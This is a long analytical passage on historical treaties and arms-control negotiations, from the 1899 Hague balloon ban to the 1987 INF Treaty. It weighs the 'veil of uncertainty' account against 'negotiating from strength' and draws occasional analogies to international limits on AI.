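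## Treaties signed before anyone knew who would gain

Governments have sometimes signed treaties limiting a new technology, or the use of an unexplored place, before any of them could tell who would benefit. These treaties show how states behave when they have a great deal to lose, which laboratory experiments cannot reproduce. But they differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why the parties agreed.

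### Evidence from the Arctic

In 1989, Oran Young predicted that states can succeed in creating an international regime only if imperfect information keeps them behind a veil of uncertainty. Young and Osherenko (1993) tested this and several other predictions in *Polar politics*. Their team studied six attempts to deal with Arctic resources or environmental problems, including the hunting of fur seals and polar bears, the status of the Svalbard archipelago and damage to the ozone layer. Five of the attempts produced a regime, but the attempt to deal with Arctic haze, air pollution that drifts north from industrial regions, did not.

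Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, in their survey *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (1996), report that the case studies contradicted only two of the predictions, each in a single case. This supports the veil less than it seems to, because only a regime that states created without a veil could contradict Young's prediction, and states creating a lasting regime are nearly always unsure about something. The failure over Arctic haze is not evidence either way, because Young did not claim that uncertainty guarantees success. Six cases are also too few to separate the effect of uncertainty from the effects of the other factors he identified. He expected success to depend on a fair option, a simple solution, good leadership and effective ways of securing compliance, and to be more likely after a sudden crisis.

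Two of the successes can also be explained without a veil of uncertainty. The parties to the fur seal convention of 1911 already knew their positions when they made the deal. Canadian and Japanese crews stopped hunting at sea, and in return the United States and Russia, which owned the breeding islands, promised Canada and Japan 15% each of the skins they took on land.

The First World War interrupted negotiations over Svalbard. Levy and colleagues note that the regime of 1920 was radically different from the proposals of 1914. Before the war, diplomats had discussed having Norway, Sweden and Russia run the islands together. The treaty gave them to Norway. The states that negotiated it in Paris, without Germany or Russia, already knew who had won the war.

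Young later softened his claim. In a 1995 survey, he, Levy and Zürn wrote that states can reach agreement by several routes, including deals between parties that have a clear sense of what each could gain. They thought it would probably be fruitless to look for conditions that every success requires. On this view, a veil of uncertainty may help some negotiations, but others succeed without it.

### How states write treaties when they are unsure

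Barbara Koremenos has studied far more treaties, although she mainly asks how states design agreements rather than why they sign them. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) treats uncertainty as an obstacle to agreement, because a government may refuse to sign if it expects later events to change what it gains. An end date insures against this, since a government that does badly can leave or renegotiate when the term runs out. Her model predicts that states will use end dates more when they are more uncertain or more averse to risk, and less when end dates are more burdensome. A random sample of treaties strongly supported these predictions.

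For her later book, *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos drew a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations' register of treaties. Researchers studied each agreement's background and recorded which problems the parties had faced. They distinguished uncertainty about how other states would behave, about what those states wanted, and about how the world would turn out. The last is the closest to Young's veil. Classifying agreements this way takes judgement, and people who know what happened to an agreement may find it hard to say how uncertain its future once looked.

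The typical agreement in the sample has an end date and lets parties withdraw. It has no escape clause, which would let a party suspend its obligations in unusual circumstances. Koremenos found end dates in more than 80% of the economic agreements but in just over half of the environmental ones.

Earlier evidence for this comes from *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001), which summarised eight case studies of international institutions. Five of the studies examined whether states make their arrangements more flexible when they are less sure how the world will turn out, and all five found that they do.

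Brennan and Buchanan expected people to accept lasting rules more easily because nobody can foresee how such rules will affect them. The governments that Koremenos studied tend instead to respond to uncertainty by agreeing to rules that expire.

An end date also protects the eventual leader, who is not the party Forethought wants to protect. Suppose, using invented figures, that two evenly matched rivals each gain 1 a year from a limit. After five years one pulls ahead, and from then on the leader loses 2 a year from the limit while the follower gains 3. Under a 30-year treaty, the eventual leader would lose 45 overall and the eventual follower would gain 80. Under a five-year treaty, both would gain 5, and the leader could then refuse to renew.

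At even odds, a risk-neutral government would prefer the long treaty, which is worth 17.5 to it on average. A government that mainly feared being bound by a treaty after it had won would choose the short one, but the short treaty ends just when the loser begins to need its protection.

The four agreements in the rest of this section all opened for signature before anyone had made much use of the technology or place they covered. The agreements differ widely in how long they bind the parties.

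| Agreement | Term | How parties could leave or reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration on balloons (1899) | Five years | Leave on a year's notice |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | No end date | Call a review conference after 30 years |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | No end date | Leave on a year's notice |
| Seabed mining rules (1982) | No end date | Leave on a year's notice, or change the rules at a review conference 15 years after commercial mining began |

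### Bombs from balloons

In 1899, delegates from 26 states met in The Hague at the invitation of Tsar Nicholas II of Russia. They could not agree on any limit on armies or military budgets, but most of them signed a declaration that banned dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years. The ban applied only in wars in which every belligerent was a party to the declaration.

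No country had a useful lead, because nobody yet had an aircraft that could carry many bombs to a chosen target. The delegates first favoured a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American army officer, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that the balloons of the time could only scatter small amounts of explosive almost at random, whereas later aircraft might strike accurately and shorten battles.

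The ban is a clear case of states using a short treaty term to deal with uncertainty. But Crozier was uncertain about what aircraft would be able to do, and he did not argue that states should sign because none of them knew who would lead. A simpler explanation for the ban is that aircraft had little military value, so the states that signed gave up almost nothing.

When governments met again in 1907, the declaration had expired and airships had improved. The French army had one in service, and Count Zeppelin was making long flights in Germany. France and Germany, which had both signed in 1899, refused to renew the ban. Britain had refused in 1899 but now signed. Its army flew its first airship only that September, and aircraft threatened to remove the protection that the sea and a large navy gave Britain.

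The veil argument predicts this pattern, in which states that have learned they are ahead refuse a limit they once accepted, but it does not explain every decision. Russia, Italy and Japan also refused, although none of them led in airships. The United States signed even though the Wright brothers had flown there in 1903, but its army had not yet bought an aeroplane. Many governments had begun to see bombing from the air as useful, which explains more of the refusals than leadership does. Britain's change of mind is harder to explain without considering its position.

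The new ban was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met. Italy, which had not signed, dropped bombs from aeroplanes in Libya in 1911. The declaration did not apply to the First World War either, because several of the main powers in that war were not parties.

### Antarctica

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. They included the United States, the Soviet Union and seven countries with territorial claims. The claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The treaty bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. It also freezes the territorial claims. No party has to give up its claim or recognise anyone else's, and nobody can make a new one.

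According to its preamble, the Antarctic Treaty was meant mainly to keep Antarctica peaceful and to continue the scientific cooperation of the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, in which all twelve signatories had taken part. The United States had the largest presence there, but no government knew whether the continent would ever be worth controlling, which probably made it easier to freeze the territorial claims. The negotiators left mining out of the treaty.

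But greater uncertainty had not produced an agreement earlier. In 1948, governments knew even less about the continent's resources, yet most of the seven claimants rejected a United States proposal for some form of joint rule with them. Levy and colleagues include Antarctica among the cases in which states needed two decades or more to agree. Between 1948 and 1959, the Soviet Union set up stations in Antarctica, and scientists from rival countries got used to working together there. Either change could explain the agreement just as well as uncertainty can.

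The parties also gave up little by signing the treaty. Bases in Antarctica would have been expensive to supply and far from most military targets, so both superpowers saved money by not competing militarily there. Compliance was easy to check too, because there were few stations and the treaty lets observers from the main parties enter any of them at any time.

Moorhouse cites the treaty as a precedent for renegotiating a deal in stages, but Article XII provides for less than that. None of the treaty's terms expire after 30 years, but from 1991 any party with a vote in the regular meetings could call a conference to review how the treaty was working. If that conference approved a change that did not take effect within two years, any party could give notice to leave.

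No party called for a review conference when the date arrived. Instead, the governments signed a protocol in 1991 that bans mining, after Australia and France had rejected rules that would have allowed it. The protocol has a similar option for review from 2048. Nobody has yet found a way to make money from Antarctic minerals or to dominate the continent, so the treaty has never had to restrain a clear winner.

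### Outer space

The Outer Space Treaty was negotiated while it was still somewhat uncertain who would lead in space. In the first half of 1966, the Soviet Union and the United States each landed an uncrewed craft safely on the Moon. In May, President Lyndon Johnson called for a treaty on the exploration of the Moon and other celestial bodies, arguing that governments should act while the time was right. Both superpowers submitted drafts in June, and the treaty opened for signature in January 1967. The American programme was advancing quickly, but the first crewed landing was still two and a half years away.

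The Outer Space Treaty forbids states from claiming territory in space, putting nuclear weapons in orbit or building military bases on the Moon. When American astronauts planted a flag on the Moon in 1969, the United States made no territorial claim, and Congress declared in law that the flag was not one. The United States thus kept to a limit it had accepted before the race was over, as the veil argument requires. This was a fairly easy test, because territory on the Moon would have been almost impossible to use or defend.

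The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit also required countries to give up little of military value. Missiles launched from the ground were cheaper and more accurate than bombs in orbit would have been, and the treaty allowed both these missiles and spy satellites. The treaty includes no way to check what a satellite is carrying, so easy verification does not explain the ban.

The Soviet Union also kept an option open by testing a weapon that would enter orbit but come down before completing a full circuit. In November 1967, the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, disclosed the programme and said it did not break the treaty.

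Koremenos and colleagues cite the Outer Space Treaty as an example of an institution built around "rigid promises", although a party can leave on a year's notice. By their theory, states facing so much uncertainty should have wanted more flexibility. The treaty's vague wording may have provided it. According to Hasenclever and colleagues, Young thought a simple formula could help negotiators agree and preserve the veil of uncertainty, by leaving much for the parties to settle later.

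Vague treaty terms put countries that fall behind at a disadvantage. The Outer Space Treaty forbids claims to territory but does not say who owns minerals that a company extracts. In 2015, once mining had begun to look possible, the leading country settled the question in its own favour when the US Congress decided that American companies could own what they extracted.

Even so, agreements often outlast the conditions that produced them. Levy and colleagues report that when relations between East and West worsened between 1979 and 1984, governments kept cooperating on issues where they already had established rules, such as pollution in the Baltic Sea. On issues without such rules, such as the working conditions of foreign journalists, relations got worse. But no government could have gained lasting dominance by breaking those rules, so agreements may not last as well in a race for a decisive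 strategic advantage.

### Mining the deep seabed

Large areas of the deep ocean floor hold nodules, lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In 1970, before anyone had mined them commercially, President Richard Nixon proposed that states give up all national claims to the deep seabed and share revenue from it with poorer countries. Later that year, the United Nations General Assembly declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, and no state voted against the declaration. The United States had some of the most capable companies, but at that early stage it was willing to accept generous terms, at least in principle.

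The detailed rules were much harder to agree on. By the late 1970s, groups of American, Canadian, European and Japanese companies had tested mining equipment in the Pacific. Countries that produced the same metals on land wanted to keep seabed production low. Many governments therefore had a good idea of how each rule would affect them.

The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 would have put an international authority in charge of mining licences and given it its own mining enterprise. The rules capped production and obliged private companies to sell their technology to the enterprise. A review conference could later have changed the system, and any changes that enough states ratified would have bound the others too.

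President Ronald Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. His government objected to the compulsory sale of technology, the limits on production and possible amendments that could bind the United States without its consent. The refusal fits the veil argument, since the United States knew that its companies were among the leaders in seabed mining. But a change of government explains it at least as well. Under President Jimmy Carter, American negotiators had come close to accepting a text in 1980, when those companies already had the same lead.

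Other industrial countries also stayed out. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) report that the countries rejecting the rules produced more than 60% of the world's gross national product. The convention could not stop the few outsiders with the necessary technology from mining. Hasenclever and colleagues call this kind of situation a suasion game, in which one side is content without cooperation and the other side can change the first side's mind only with threats or rewards. The scholars they survey consider it the hardest kind of situation in which to build a regime.

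The developing countries gave way. Braeuninger and Koenig note that their main coalition at the United Nations, the Group of 77, signalled in 1989 that it was willing to renegotiate. The General Assembly adopted a revised agreement in July 1994. The revision removed the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology, guaranteed the United States a seat on the authority's council if it joined, and ended the review conference's power to impose amendments.

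This looks like negotiating from strength, since the countries that could mine held out and those that could not made most of the concessions. But metal prices had fallen and large-scale mining seemed far away, so the leading countries also had less reason to insist on their advantage. The end of the Cold War had also weakened support for state control of industry. Most industrial countries joined after the revision. The United States signed the revised agreement, but the Senate did not approve it. In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for seabed mining in international waters under American law.

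One rule from 1982 that survived the revision shows how negotiators can create uncertainty on purpose. A company applying for a site has to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The authority then chooses which part to reserve for its own enterprise or for developing countries. Because the company does not know which part it will get, it has a reason to divide the area fairly. The same method could help two governments share something divisible, such as computing power in a joint facility, but it would not help them decide who may build a system that only one of them can control.

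Hasenclever and colleagues also describe a study of conflicts between East and West, in which states agreed much less readily about things they value by comparison with a rival, such as weapons, than about things they value for themselves, such as income. The space and seabed agreements don't fit this pattern. The superpowers took about half a year to agree on the space treaty, which dealt with nuclear weapons in orbit, while the rules on seabed metals took until 1994. This is probably because weapons in orbit seemed to be of little use to anyone, whereas several governments expected to gain or lose money from the seabed. People already expect AI to bring both income and military power, which makes it more like the airships of 1907 than the balloons of 1899.

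### Attempts that failed

Koremenos's sample contains only agreements that states concluded, because the United Nations does not register failed talks. Successful treaties alone therefore cannot show how often uncertainty helps. Suppose governments tried to agree 40 times while the outcome was uncertain and succeeded 10 times, and tried 10 times when there was a clear leader and succeeded five times. An archive of treaties would hold twice as many signed under uncertainty, even though the success rate was half as high (25% against 50%). Koremenos and colleagues warn of a related problem in their own case studies, which leave out cases where a cause was present but had no effect, and so could make that cause look sufficient.

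Failed early talks are hard to count because some end before anyone writes a draft, and historians have less reason to study them. The Hague conference of 1899 is unusually helpful because its published proceedings record what the delegates rejected.

Russia proposed a ban on submarines at the same conference that banned bombing from balloons. Submarines were still experimental, and nobody knew how much they would matter in war or who would benefit most. France, which had some of the most advanced submarines, opposed the ban, and so did the United States. Several countries with small navies opposed it too, since a cheap submarine might help them defend their coasts against a much larger fleet.

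Uncertainty about the outcome therefore gave weaker states a reason to refuse, because they were behind in battleships and hoped the new weapon would improve their position. The doctrine of negotiating from strength predicts this. A country that is behind in AI might think the same way about a new method that needs fewer advanced chips. It may see an early limit as protection for the current leader, even when the limit applies equally to everyone.

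The Moon Agreement of 1979, which extended the idea of a common heritage to the Moon's resources, failed even though nobody knew at the time whether mining there would ever be profitable. The United States was plainly ahead in sending people to the Moon, but no country had a lead in lunar mining. Governments would have given up little in the near future by signing. American opponents objected largely because of what the agreement might prevent later, including private companies profiting from space.

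The negotiators had also put off the hardest question, how to regulate mining. They promised to set up rules when mining was about to become feasible, by which time governments would have a much better idea of whose companies would do it. None of the five countries that have landed a spacecraft safely on the Moon has become a party to the treaty.

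## The record of negotiating from strength

The industrial countries that held out for better seabed rules, and got them, did roughly what the doctrine of negotiating from strength recommends. Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, gave the doctrine its best-known form in early 1950, a few months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. According to Time, he told a news conference that agreements with the Soviet government were useful only when they registered "facts or a situation which exists".

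*Summary of the main points concerning the relationship between US and USSR* (Love, 1950), a State Department memorandum, sets out Acheson's reasoning. He argued that weakness anywhere in the non-communist world tempted the Soviet Union to expand, so no agreement about a weak area would last. Building up strength there would widen the range of issues on which the two sides could agree. He gave the example of Berlin, where the Soviet Union had violated Western rights until the airlift left it with nothing to gain by doing so. He opposed calling for talks right away because he thought they could succeed only if the United States made dangerous concessions.

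The airlift restored an arrangement that already existed, which is easier than winning a new limit. Acheson also wanted far more than arms limits. Love lists seven areas in which Acheson expected the Soviet leaders to cooperate. One was controlling atomic energy and other arms, and another was free elections to unify Germany, Austria and Korea. Stalin would probably have refused those elections however strong the United States was.

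The Australian scholar Coral Bell traced how negotiating from strength became Western policy and why it failed in *Negotiation from Strength* (1962). Several contributors to Ball and Lee's *Power and International Relations* (2014), a collection in her honour, discuss the book. Bell took the phrase to mean improving the military balance and then using the new position to seek a better settlement. This approach assumed that diplomacy could produce a settlement, whereas supporters of containment expected the struggle to end only when the Soviet Union changed from within.

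James Richardson, one of the contributors, explains that Bell's main criticism was that Western leaders were so intent on building up their forces that they failed to notice how strong their overall position already was in the early to mid-1950s. By the early 1960s, Soviet diplomacy had narrowed the agenda to the status of West Berlin. Michael Wesley adds that, in Bell's account, the political mood at home kept Acheson's successor, John Foster Dulles, from negotiating at the best time.

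The doctrine of negotiating from strength has a practical weakness, because a government that is behind has a reason to delay talks until it is ahead, and one already ahead can nearly always find a reason to wait for a larger lead.

### Why a weaker rival might give way

Kydd gives a formal version of the argument in *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000). In his model, two states disagree over how to divide something, such as territory. One makes a demand, both decide how much to spend on weapons, and then they bargain again. If they still disagree, either can attack. Weapons improve a state's chance of winning a war and so help it get better terms, but they use up money it would rather spend on other things.

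If each state knows what the other can afford, there is no arms race. Both can work out how a race would end, so they agree at the start on terms that reflect that outcome and buy only enough weapons to deter an attack. A race can begin when the challenger's wealth is secret. A poor challenger would like to pass for a rich one, so a sceptical rival rejects any demand and waits to see what the challenger builds. A rich challenger then arms heavily and gets its way, while a poor one settles for what it already has. Neither case leads to war, because both states can tell from the spending who is stronger. A more trusting rival gives way at once, sometimes to a poor challenger that is bluffing.

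A simplified example with invented figures shows when the weaker side should give way. Suppose a leader demands a concession that would make the follower lose 30, and resisting would require the follower to spend 10 on extra weapons. A follower that resists spends the 10 in any case, and also loses the 30 if the leader can afford the race. It should therefore resist as long as it thinks the chance that the leader can afford the race is below two-thirds. If resisting cost 20, it should give way once that chance passed one-third.

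So a show of strength can work by changing what the follower expects, and it works better when racing is expensive. But Kydd also takes the model to support a common criticism of arms control, that it is hard to achieve when it is most needed. A follower that doubts the leader's strength has to see it tested in a race, which is what an agreement would have prevented.

In this model, uncertainty about position causes the trouble. Once that uncertainty is removed, both sides also know who would win, which might not be true in a real race. The model explains the follower's concessions better than it explains why the leader would accept a limit on itself, since the leader's only reason to do so is to save money.

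Bargaining chips can give both sides a reason to agree. A bargaining chip is a weapon that a government builds, or threatens to build, to trade it away. The trade works when the rival fears the weapon more than its owner wants it. Suppose a new missile is worth 3 to its owner and would do 8 worth of harm to the rival. The owner should give it up for any concession worth more than 3 to itself, and the rival should offer any concession that harms it by less than 8.

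A bargaining chip loses its value if the rival expects the owner to cancel it anyway, or if the owner becomes unwilling to give it up. In 1973, Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, supported a long-range cruise missile partly as something to trade, but the Pentagon later resisted giving it up.

### Battleships in 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning large new warships. Britain still had the biggest fleet, but the United States had 15 battleships and battlecruisers under construction that would have given it the largest. Japan was spending about a third of its government budget on its navy, with an economy less than a fifth the size of America's.

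The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 with an offer that surprised the other delegates. According to Mark Munson, an American naval officer, Hughes proposed a ten-year break in naval construction and a fixed ratio of 10 to 10 to 6 for the American, British and Japanese fleets. Hughes also proposed that the United States scrap 30 ships, including the 15 it was building, and that Japan scrap 17.

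Japan asked for a ratio of 10 to 7 between the American fleet and its own, instead of 10 to 6. Its naval planners believed that an attacking fleet had to be about one and a half times as large as the defending one to win. At 10 to 7, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, which they thought was just too small. At 10 to 6, it would be 1.67 times as large, above the size they thought an attacker needed.

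The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* explains that Japan accepted a lower ratio of capital ships, and in return the United States and Britain limited the fortification of their forward bases in the western Pacific. Without strong bases there, an American fleet would struggle to fight near Japan early in a war. The five-power treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

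Of the five cases in this section, the Washington Naval Treaty fits the doctrine best. Everyone knew how the navies ranked, and the treaty formalized that ranking. Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted an inferior fleet because he thought his country could not afford a race against the United States. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's telegrams, so Hughes knew Tokyo would settle for a 10:6 ratio in America's favor if he held firm.

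But American strength was largely potential. Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships under construction, and Hughes gave way on the bases because he believed, correctly according to The National Interest, that Congress would not fund them in peacetime. In Kydd's terms, the United States was a rich challenger that might not have been willing to spend. Japan could not count on that reluctance, and a failed conference might well have made Americans more willing to pay.

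Who won is also debatable. The National Interest concludes that the deal left Japan dominant in the western Pacific. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties*, an American critique published in April 1922, went further, calling the outcome "an unprecedented naval victory" for Japan and dismissing the argument over ratios as a distraction. On this reading, the agreement worked because each country got superiority in the waters it cared about most, making it more a fair exchange than a surrender by the weaker side. The United States also offered to scrap far more than Japan did, although the doctrine implies that the follower would make the larger sacrifices.

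Many Japanese officers still saw it as a surrender. In *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, Asada (1993) used Japanese naval records to trace the growing opposition among officers, particularly on the Naval General Staff. That opposition led to a violent clash inside the navy in the early 1930s. In December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the treaty. The terms, which publicly ranked the follower below the leader, lasted about 15 years and gave their opponents in Tokyo a grievance throughout.

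### The atomic monopoly

The United States had a much larger advantage in 1946, when it owned the world's only atomic bombs, though fewer than a dozen. Acheson, then second in command at the State Department, still hoped for an early agreement. In March, he and David Lilienthal, a senior public official, produced a report that proposed an international agency to regulate the production of atomic energy. American Foreign Relations' *Cold Warriors Dean Acheson* calls the report a sincere but doomed attempt to meet Soviet concerns about the American monopoly.

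President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June, and Baruch made its terms stricter. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards. Any country that broke the rules would face punishment, and no great power could use its veto to avoid it. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

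Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then discuss how to enforce the ban. At the end of the year, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never carried out, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

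A supporter of the doctrine can explain the refusal, because Stalin had good reason to think that the American monopoly would be short. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies had supplied detailed information about the American design. He therefore had little reason to accept terms that would leave him without a bomb. But this defence makes the doctrine much less useful as advice, because a government can hardly know when it has enough strength if even a monopoly on the atomic bomb was not enough.

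The Baruch Plan may have failed more because of its terms than because of the balance of forces. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its programme while the United States still had its bombs. Even after the United States destroyed them, its scientists would have known how to make more, while Soviet scientists would never have tested one. The United States also exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks. A more generous offer might also have failed, given how secretive Stalin's government was, but the plan's failure is not evidence that it would have.

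Nobody tried to negotiate an agreement on nuclear weapons before there was a clear leader. In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr urged President Franklin Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before it was finished. They decided to keep it secret. They already expected to build it first, so uncertainty about who would lead gave them little reason to accept Bohr's proposal.

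### The hydrogen bomb test that went ahead

In 1952, American officials considered approaching the Soviet Union before they had secured a new lead. The United States was preparing to test a hydrogen bomb that autumn, and the weapon was expected to be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the Second World War, urged Secretary of State Dean Acheson to postpone the test. A State Department panel under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer set out the case for delaying it.

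The panel hoped the two powers might agree never to test such a weapon. The agreement would need no inspectors, because each side could detect so large an explosion from far away. If the Soviet Union broke the agreement, the United States could soon test its own weapon. Waiting would also deny Soviet scientists the chance to learn about the American design from a test's fallout.

Truman's advisers rejected the idea in October, so the Soviet Union never received an offer. The test took place on 1 November, three days before a presidential election, and released about 700 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb.

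Those who agreed with Acheson saw no point in giving up a likely lead in exchange for a promise. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later gave them some support when he wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

But American officials were not confident of their lead when they made the decision. They did not know how far the Soviet Union had got, and they knew that the spy Klaus Fuchs had passed on early American ideas about the weapon. They feared that they might come second if they waited. This uncertainty about their position pushed them to hurry, as it does in the race models. The Korean War and the election made restraint harder still.

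The United States gained the lead in thermonuclear weapons, but this did not produce an agreed limit. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear device in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The first treaty restricting nuclear tests came in 1963, when both countries had large arsenals, and it still allowed underground tests.

### Missile defences and multiple warheads

When the superpowers began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969, the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in the number of land-based missiles. The United States was ahead in two newer technologies: missile defences, and missiles that carried several warheads, each of which could be aimed at a different target.

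The United States and the Soviet Union limited only their missile defences. In 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had refused to discuss such limits, arguing that defences saved lives. His government was already building a system around Moscow. The United States then started its own programme, called Safeguard, which survived in the Senate in August 1969 only because the vice-president broke a tie. Nixon's officials defended it as a bargaining chip. Once talks began, Soviet negotiators turned out to want limits on defences more than anything else.

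The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of missile launchers, leaving the Soviet Union with about 1,600 on land and the United States with 1,054.

The change in the Soviet position makes the bargaining chip look successful. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons for negotiating limits (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the treaty. If so, the administration wanted an edge over the Soviet Union as well as greater safety for both sides.

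The timing also fits another explanation, that growing equality made the treaty acceptable. The Soviet Union had refused while it was behind in missiles and agreed when it was roughly level. Both governments also doubted that the defences would work well, since an attacker could overwhelm them by adding warheads, which cost less. Safeguard had so little support in Congress that Nixon may have traded away something he would soon have lost. The Soviet negotiators could not be sure he would lose it, just as Japan could not be sure about the American bases in 1921.

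Multiple warheads were a more dangerous technology. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and it takes two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would use all its missiles to destroy half of its rival's. With three, it could destroy all 1,000 using 667 missiles and have 333 left. Each side then has a reason to fire first in a crisis.

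The United States began deploying missiles with multiple warheads in 1970. That April, it proposed a ban on testing and deploying them, enforced by inspectors on Soviet territory. It had good reason to expect Moscow to refuse. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested any, wanted to ban producing and deploying them but not testing them. Each proposal suited the country that made it, and the agreements of 1972 did not limit multiple warheads.

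The American lead lasted only a few years. The Soviet Union tested multiple warheads in 1973 and soon deployed them on missiles larger than the American ones. American strategists began to worry that their own silos were vulnerable. In 1974, Kissinger said he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully in 1969 and 1970. The United States had kept its advantage out of the negotiations when it could still have traded it for Soviet concessions.

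### Missiles in Europe

In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union began replacing its older missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. NATO had no comparable missiles on land. In its dual-track decision of December 1979, NATO agreed to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 and, in the meantime, to offer to negotiate limits on both sides' weapons.

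President Ronald Reagan went further in 1981, offering to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. Soviet leaders refused, partly because they hoped the huge protests in Western Europe would stop the deployment without any Soviet concessions. When the first missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

The talks resumed in 1985, and in December 1987 Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

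The treaty closely followed Reagan's original offer, so supporters of the doctrine often cite it. The American missiles made good bargaining chips because Soviet commanders feared that the fastest could hit their headquarters within about ten minutes, while several West European governments would have been glad to be rid of them. But NATO was behind in this kind of weapon when it made the decision, so the case shows a follower catching up as much as a leader using its advantage.

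The best rival explanation is political change in Moscow. The United States had threatened to deploy its missiles since 1979 and began deploying them in 1983, but no agreement came until after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. He wanted to cut military spending, and he doubted that more weapons made his country safer. He also accepted terms that his predecessors had rejected, including leaving British and French missiles out of the count.

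These explanations are more compatible than their supporters sometimes admit. Without a leader like Gorbachev, the Soviets would probably have kept responding to the American missiles as they did in 1983, by walking out of the talks. But those missiles were the only comparable weapons the United States could give up, and they made it easier for Gorbachev to justify scrapping so many of his own. It is much less clear that American strength brought Gorbachev to power or changed his mind.

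According to Wesley's chapter in Ball and Lee, Bell gave an unusual account of how Reagan's strength had mattered. She argued that his fierce language and planned "Star Wars" missile defence cornered Moscow, while his milder conduct kept the rivalry from getting out of control. Wesley finds it hard to see why experienced Soviet leaders would panic at Reagan's words and be calmed by his actions.

Star Wars is also an example of a bargaining chip that Reagan never traded for anything. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in long-range missiles if Reagan would confine the programme to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the summit failed. Four months later, Gorbachev dropped that condition for a treaty on the missiles in Europe, and Star Wars may have added to the pressure on him to do so.

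Reagan's reputation may have helped at home as well. *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, examines the idea that hawkish leaders have a political advantage in pursuing dovish policies, but notes that past studies found mixed evidence for it. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5. Jimmy Carter, whom critics thought too soft on the Soviet Union, had signed a second SALT treaty in 1979 but never won Senate approval for it. If this explanation is right, Reagan's toughness mattered partly because it reassured American senators, whatever its effect in Moscow.

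### When an advantage led to limits

The table separates the two parts of SALT because they turned out so differently.

| Case | Did the side with the advantage want a limit? | Could the other side catch up? | Was the advantage easy to trade? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Yes, mainly to save money | Only at a ruinous cost | Yes, ships could be scrapped | Limits until 1936 |
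| Atomic bomb, 1946 | Yes, but with controls first | Yes, within three years | No, the knowledge would remain | No agreement |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1952 | No | Yes, within about three years | Yes, before the test | No offer |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, most were not yet built | Limits until 2002 |
| Multiple warheads, 1972 | Not enough to accept a ban it could not inspect | Yes, within about five years | Yes, before deployment | No limit |
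| Missiles in Europe, 1987 | Yes | Already ahead in this weapon, but with a weaker economy | Yes | Both sides' missiles scrapped |

The stronger side's wishes seem to matter most, and that side was often the obstacle to agreement. Each successful limit covered something the stronger side could do without, such as battleships that Congress did not want to fund or defences that probably would not work. Where it valued its advantage, it either made no offer or made one that the other side was likely to refuse.

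The follower's prospects matter too, as the doctrine says. Japan signed because it expected to lose a race. The Soviet Union refused Baruch's terms when it expected to catch up, and it did catch up. The opportunity to negotiate from strength is therefore rather narrow, because the follower has to believe that the lead will last while the leader has to believe that it is not worth keeping. Both beliefs were present in 1922, partly because battleships were so expensive that even the likely winner wanted to stop.

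Governments usually found it easier to trade away an unfinished weapon than one already in service. Cancelling a ship under construction, for example, is easier than sinking one that already has a crew. Bell suggested a reason when she wrote that states care more about avoiding losses than about making gains. The INF Treaty is an exception, because the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed working missiles under it. Knowledge is the hardest advantage to give up. This matters for AI because a government can dismantle a data centre but cannot make its researchers forget how they trained a model.

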